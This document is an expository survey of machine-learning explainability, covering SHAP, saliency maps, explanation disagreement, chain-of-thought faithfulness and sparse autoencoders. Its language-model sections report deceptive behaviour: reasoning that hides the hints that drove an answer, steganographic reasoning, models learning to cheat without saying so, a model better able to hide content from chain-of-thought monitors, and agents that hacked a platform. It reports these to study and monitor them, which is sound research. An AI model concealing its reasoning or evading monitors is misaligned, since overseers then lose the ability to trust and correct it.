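Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a tiny model to show how far a SHAP score can be from what a reader would expect. The model has two yes-or-no features, and its four possible inputs are equally common:

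| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The two features are independent, so the marginal and conditional conventions give the same expected outputs:

- With nothing known, v = (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3/4.
- With only feature 1 known, v = (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.
- With only feature 2 known, v = (3/2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5/4.
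- With both known, v = 1.

Two features can come in two orders, so each change has a weight of ½:

score of feature 1 = ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

score of feature 2 = ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output stays at 1, even if feature 2 is switched to 0. Switching only feature 1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2. Yet SHAP assigns all the credit to feature 2 and none to feature 1.

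Feature 1 scores zero because learning its value raises the expected output if nothing else is known and lowers it by the same amount if feature 2 is known, so the two effects cancel. Feature 2's score comes entirely from inputs in which feature 1 is 0, which do not include the case being explained. An exact zero requires carefully chosen numbers, but the ranking can be misleading without them. If the output for (0, 1) were 1.4 instead of 1.5, feature 1 would score about 0.04 and feature 2 about 0.24. Létoffé and colleagues also construct smooth models with continuous inputs for which the scores are misleading in the same way.

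A defender of SHAP can reply that these scores are a correct answer to a different question, namely how to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Here that difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the two scores add up to it. Averaged over both orders in which the features can be learned, learning feature 1 does not change the expected output, while learning feature 2 raises it by 1/4. This is all true, and it may be what an analyst wants to know about an unusual case.

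The defence is sound, but it does not help people who use the scores to answer a different question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may be right, but the two-feature model shows that a score of zero does not establish it.

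Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that keep the Shapley formula but replace v. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. In the example, fixing feature 1 guarantees the output and fixing feature 2 does not, so their scores are 1 and 0.

They compared the two kinds of score on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris, a small dataset about flowers, 0.37 on census data about income, and 0 on the digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but fair for many of the others. The comparison cannot show which score is better. By definition, the corrected score identifies features that could change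 the output, but it gives a feature that can shift the output slightly the same weight as one that can shift it a lot. For complex models, the software also checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends far beyond small, unusual examples. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score its function would get alone.

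SHAP has both properties, and so does *Integrated Gradients*, a popular method for neural networks. A feature's *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies this average by the total change in the feature.

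The loan applicant illustrates why such methods fail. In the bank's formula, her balance of $4,000 contributes 8 points, and the typical applicant's $12,000 contributes 24. Any complete and linear method with the typical applicant as its baseline gives her balance a score of 8 − 24 = −16. Suppose a second model assigns the same points to those two balances, but the contribution falls between $3,000 and $5,000 before climbing steeply. Her score is again −16. Saving another $500 would raise her total under the first model and lower it under the second, but nobody can tell from the −16 which model the bank is using.

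The proof generalises this trick. Take any two local behaviours that a user would like to tell apart, such as rising and falling. One can build a model with each behaviour near the case in question and then adjust both models far away from it until their attributions are equal. A user who sees only the attribution must then give the same answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

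*Sensitivity* is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and *specificity* is the probability of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem applies when the features take more than a few values, the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the adjusted ones. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and attributions recover their behaviour exactly. More importantly, the guarantee concerns the worst case, and the theorem does not establish whether networks trained on real data resemble the awkward constructions in its proof.

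Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that failures are common. One is a calculation for the simple curves a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of the curves. The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network.

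SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and plain gradients, which describe the model only near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The tabular results are more troubling because the questions tested resemble those a real applicant would ask. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions.

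Their remedy is to state the task first and then query the model directly. To find out whether another $10,000 in the bank would be enough for the loan, the bank can change that number and run the model once more. Checking whether the output reacts to a feature anywhere within a range takes more runs. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. Then n random queries within a range of width δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

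1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries succeed 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. Direct querying is therefore practical for specific questions but takes far too many queries for a general survey of a large model. It also requires access to the model, which the applicant does not have.

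### Saliency maps of random networks

Experiments raised doubts about attribution methods before the theorem did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned, as they should if they describe that learning.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. The maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. A method whose map barely changes when the weights are randomized cannot help anyone debug the model.

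After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, the Integrated Gradients map for a picture of a junco still showed the bird's outline, although its pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the bird enters the map directly. They found a similar effect when they shuffled the training labels and let networks memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet some of their maps still looked reasonable. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, produces pictures much like those of the methods that failed.

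Rudin describes a related weakness of saliency maps. The map for "Siberian husky" can look essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" when both are made from one picture. Readers can't see this if they are shown only the map for the correct answer.

Later work has made the randomisation test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images used. When a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. In the revised test, each image contained several objects and the network had to attend to only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. A method's failure in the original test may therefore be partly due to the images.

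Passing either version of the test proves little. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless coloured dots would pass, because different weights would give different dots. Researchers sometimes infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the test to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

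### Cues that nobody is looking for

Engineers often hope explanations will reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background, but they already knew about the snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would help someone who did not know what to look for.

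They planted false cues in the training data for three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty carried the tag. A network counted as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks that switched less than 10% of the time.

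When the researchers knew about the cue and used images that contained it, attribution methods detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they used only images without the cue, as an engineer unaware of it might, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a faulty network from a normal one. The methods also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it.

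A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gave an even less favourable result. Participants saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for use. Some had received a warning about possible false cues. Without the warning, none of the explanation methods helped participants detect that the classifier relied on such cues. With it, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method tests whether the model responds to a concept the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect the cue.

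*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well different kinds of explanation can reveal an unknown false cue and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But a score for the information in an explanation is weaker evidence than a person noticing the hospital tag in it. The earlier study still suggests that, in practice, people who know the subject should first list possible false cues, and that explanations or direct queries can then be used to check each one.

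### Explanations that contradict each other

Data scientists often apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations in American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

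The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features about defendants, they looked at the five features each method ranked highest. Agreement was fairly high, but any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. The order of the features was a more demanding test, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same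 position.

On images, agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the choice of feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches of an image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

About two dozen researchers and engineers also judged pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When they did choose, they often picked KernelSHAP.

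Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while SHAP explains how the prediction for a case differs from the average prediction. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful either, since both methods may highlight the edges of an object in an image whether or not the model relies on them. In practice, a user with two contradictory lists of important features has no evidence about which one fits her question.

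*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model both to predict accurately and to make explanation methods agree. This could improve the explanations if the training makes the model simpler around each case, because a short list of scores can then describe it better. But the methods can disagree even about a simple model. For a linear model, a gradient gives each feature's weight, whereas SHAP multiplies that weight by the feature's distance from its average, so the two can rank features differently. Also, if a model has been trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

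More recent work shows that a single method can give different results for the same model depending on the scale of the output. Delaunay studied "decision models", language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, so they give no explanation of their own to check. Suppose two clues in a patient's notes are each enough for a diagnosis. Removing one might reduce the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, which makes the clue look unimportant. The same change looks larger in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, where it is a drop from 4.5 to 2.8.

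Delaunay planted rules with known correct explanations and ran KernelSHAP on both scales. Log-odds gave better results when either clue was enough, but worse results when the rule required both. On ordinary text, neither scale was consistently better. To choose the right scale, a user would therefore already need to know something about the rule that KernelSHAP is supposed to reveal.

### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

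It would help if a user could measure how faithful each explanation is and keep the best. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three common ones can each prefer a different explanation of the same output:

- *Infidelity* treats the scores as forecasts of how much the output will change when someone alters the input, and measures the average squared error of these forecasts. Lower is better.
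- *Sufficiency* keeps only the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better, because the important features should support the output alone.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes those features and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better, because the output should depend on them.

Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features, all set to 1, and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, each of which scores every feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

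| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2, which matter a great deal in combination with the others, contribute little by themselves. If only those two remain, the output drops from 20 to 1. No single list of scores can express all of this, so each measure favors explanations that capture a different part of the model's behavior.

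Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of important features can mean that these features are enough to produce the output, that the output depends on them, or that their scores predict how changing the features would affect the output. Someone has to decide which meaning is intended before anyone can check the explanation. That decision may involve more than mathematics. American law, for instance, requires lenders to give refused borrowers the principal reasons, so the purpose of these notices affects which claim is relevant.

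This account explains the conflict in the table well, because each of the three measures correctly calculates something different. But other conflicts between measures can come from ordinary measurement error, which a clearer definition will not remove. For example, deleting words or pixels can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the deleted part was important.

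### Saying what an explanation means

If an explanation can be read in several ways, its provider could state which readings are correct. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, so that readers learn, among other things, what counted as an absent feature. Günther and colleagues propose *explanation cards* for patients and borrowers, which add plain statements of what the reader may conclude from an explanation.

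The applicant who needs $14,000 in her account might plan to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She would be assuming that the bank's suggestion will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the target cannot hurt her. Neither is certain with a complicated model. Günther and colleagues give a sample card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, which advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. According to the card, the advice stays valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. Hardly anyone would guess the condition about the checking account from the advice alone.

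They also designed a card for SHAP. In their example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a score of −0.22 in a prediction of heart disease, while 53-year-olds have scores around zero. She may infer that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. For one of their patients, the plot of age scores rose with age, but his predicted risk fell when they increased only his age. The plot did not show that the scores of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, could also change with his age.

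To build the card, the provider takes the 50 most similar patients, changes each one's age and runs the model again. The card shows the range of the resulting changes next to the SHAP scores. The doctor can read the plot in the intuitive way if the range is narrow, but if it is wide, the card carries a warning against doing so. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly like this, and here the queries are used to check the rough picture that SHAP gives.

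Günther and colleagues also explain that the intuitive reading is exactly right when a model is additive, because each SHAP score then depends only on its own feature and traces that feature's effect. The reading is approximately right when the model is almost additive near the case. SHAP is thus most trustworthy for additive models, like those that rival black boxes on many tabular datasets, but a reader could look at such a model's own curves instead. For a model with strong interactions, the card may only be able to state that the SHAP scores do not support the conclusions people would like to draw.

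A provider with an interest in the outcome can produce misleading explanations, so an independent auditor with access to the model would have to check the cards. The statements on the cards are at least precise enough to check. The auditor can test the claim that housing makes no difference by changing the housing entry and running the model again, but couldn't test a bare score of −0.22 this way.

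## How far language models can be explained

Researchers test a language model's explanations of its own answers by changing something in the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a bank asks it to assess a loan file, it can produce two kinds of account of its recommendation. A *stated rationale* is what the model writes when an employee asks for its reasons afterwards. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Companies train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to difficult questions.

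When a language model makes a recommendation and then explains it, the explanation comes too late to have caused the recommendation. It may still describe the cause correctly, but ordinary training does little to ensure this. Models learn to write explanations that resemble the ones people write, and nobody checks during this training whether the models' explanations match the computation inside the network.

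A chain of thought could be closer to the cause, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Even so, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which it can misrepresent the computation:

- *Post-hoc rationalisation*: the network has already settled on an answer by the end of the prompt, and the text only justifies it.
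- *Scaffolding*: the network needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words do not describe that computation.
- *Steganography*: the choice or order of the words carries information that a human reader cannot see.

No single test detects rationalisation, scaffolding and steganography in a model's written reasoning. Researchers test for rationalisation by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test for scaffolding by altering the written steps and checking whether the answers get worse as expected. They test for steganography by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then performs worse, its performance depended partly on the exact wording.

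### Hints in the prompt

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch. A chain of thought that argues for C without mentioning the professor has left out the cause. Over many questions, this gives a score:

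acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that the hint switched

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Young (2026) reports the main results in *Lie to Me*. The study used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a chain's length and detail are not evidence that it is complete. When further training rewarded the use of hints, models relied on them more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

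Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

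A single model's score also depends heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones while solving logic puzzles. Scoring adds further uncertainty, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss in this way.

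Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The keyword results are consistent with both explanations. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

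Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside the artificial setting of planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did better than other models but still produced unfaithful chains of thought.

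The companies' own tests of newer models support the same conclusion. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026, mainly in *system cards*, the test reports that companies publish when they release a model. Anthropic's cards consistently record some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, indicates that in some scenarios the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's. GPT-6 Astra is also much better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. This could make it easier for the model to hide something from a monitor, though having the ability does not mean that the model uses it. Google DeepMind found no such increase in control in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. The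 three companies use different tests, so these results cannot be used to rank their models.

### How much credit a plausible account deserves

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that people call a language model's account of human decisions an explanation when the evidence supports something weaker. For example, researchers may ask a model to predict which gambles people will accept and to explain why. Wang distinguishes between *decision prediction* (getting the choices right), *rationale generation* (writing a plausible account of them), and *decision explanation* (correctly identifying what produced them).

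Accurate predictions and plausible reasons are not enough to establish that a language model has explained anything. One program could predict choices from correlations, and a second could write a convincing reason for each prediction. Together they could score very well on both accuracy and plausibility without identifying any cause.

Wang asks for evidence that such a pair of programs would not produce. Suppose a model explains people's choices by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Researchers could present the same outcome as a gain instead of a loss and check whether choices change as loss aversion predicts. They would also have to rule out similar explanations, such as a general dislike of risk, and limit their conclusion to the people and task they tested.

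The same standard can apply to a model's explanation of its own answer, and the hint experiments test whether the explanation meets it. But Wang points out that an explanation can be faithful to the model's computation and still be wrong about people. For example, a chain of thought might accurately show that the model used loss aversion to predict a choice that someone made for another reason.

One objection is that human accounts are unreliable too. In an experiment that Wang cites, people gave convincing reasons for choices after the experimenters had secretly switched the outcomes. Wang replies that this is why psychologists check verbal reports against other evidence, and that language models' accounts should be checked the same way. Another objection is that an account is good enough if it helps the user. Wang accepts this when the aim is communication, but not when the account is used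 to support a scientific claim about causes. The same distinction applies in a bank. If a rationale cites an income of $50,000, the employee can compare it with the file and may catch an error, but she still would not know whether the income affected the recommendation.

### Why people still read the reasoning

A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. Young describes a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which is that the text only has to correlate with the behaviour people want to detect. If a chain of thought contains a plan to cheat on a test, a company has good reason to investigate, even though an innocent-looking chain would prove little.

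Companies therefore use *monitors*, often other language models, to read chains of thought and flag suspicious ones. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running, according to Davies and Bearman. This is the company's own judgement about something that did not happen, so experiments are better evidence. They can measure what the reasoning adds:

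uplift = share of harmful behaviour caught with the reasoning − share caught from actions alone

All three companies publish some comparison of this kind, but with different tasks and conditions.

The case for monitoring is strongest when a model cannot do a task without writing down intermediate steps, because the text must then be part of the model's computation. GPT-6 Astra is therefore a worrying development. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and wrote that the set of tasks the model can do without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this to an architecture that does more computation internally before writing anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that explanation.

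A chain of thought is also most useful as evidence when developers have not trained the model to keep unwanted content out of it. If they penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

### From activations to causes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes of an answer inside the network. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers record these and try to work out what they represent.

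The value of a single unit in the network is hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many units. Researchers call these directions *features*, but "internal features" is clearer because it distinguishes them from input variables like age or income.

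A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to find these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it rebuilds a list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction and each z is its strength for the current token. Standard training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

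squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few internal features are active at once. One layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 activations per token. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 candidate features for that layer and allowed between 80 and 320 to be active at a time.

Researchers or another language model label an internal feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. If those passages all concern Texas, the label is "Texas". The label is only a hypothesis, because activity alone does not show that the feature affects the output. Researchers test it with an *intervention*, in which they suppress or strengthen the feature and run the rest of the network.

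In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had memorised the answer or combined two facts. Features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer, although the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

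### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, rather than adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1 as schoolchildren do. One path adds rough values, about 36 and about 60, and gets about 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

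When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They also examined how the model had computed the answer in that conversation, and found the same parallel paths rather than the method it described. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but developed its own method of adding during training without any such instructions.

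The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. An intervention that changes only the expected digit supports the feature's label much more strongly than a list of similar passages does.

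The same tools can sometimes distinguish a faithful chain of thought from an invented one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. A hint experiment can reveal that such reasoning is unfaithful, and examining the model's internal features can help show what happened instead.

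Lindsey and colleagues also tested the model on a medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. In another case, about a man with possible heart failure, they could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They warn that these examples do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

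These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They traced the steps in a *replacement model*, an approximation of Claude built from 30 million internal features, so they had to check their findings by intervening on Claude itself. A person needed a few hours, according to Anthropic, to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words, so a bank could not do this for every loan file.

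### Readable features against a simple detector

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using autoencoders to detect harmful requests. They compared them with a *linear probe*, which learns from labelled examples how to weight and sum all the activations. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers had expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

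The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used one internal feature could not fit even the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

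The team made autoencoder research a lower priority. It still found autoencoders useful for spotting faults in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can achieve similar results on that task too.

These results weaken the case for using autoencoders to detect known problems. A probe needs labelled examples, so it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label, and Smith and colleagues still expect autoencoders to help find such concepts. A probe can also reliably flag a harmful request without showing how the language model processes it, which limits its value for interpretability.

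### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to emotion because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of error in research on neural networks. In one of its examples, the language model BERT had random weights and so had learned nothing, yet a simple probe of its activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The probe could do this because a random network passes on some information about the words in its input. Probes therefore detect what the activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses. This also limits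 what one can conclude from the successful detector of harmful requests.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with up to 7 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The features differed in a way that the usual scores did not reflect. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

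Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The table compares the average scores of such restricted autoencoders with those of fully trained ones.

| Test | Restricted versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
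| How well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely edits change the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders could recover those features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. A high average score therefore cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Some labelled features may still be real, since interventions like the one on "Texas" are separate evidence.

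*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each result with the same analysis of randomised networks. If the real network scores higher than 20 randomised ones, the probability of that by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. Adebayo's test of saliency maps uses the same principle. This is a minimal requirement, because a method can pass and still support several incompatible explanations.

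### Many circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a part of a network that reproduces a particular behaviour without the rest. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a behaviour has only one. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
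- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 different interpretations of what its units calculated, or about 45,500 across all 85. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

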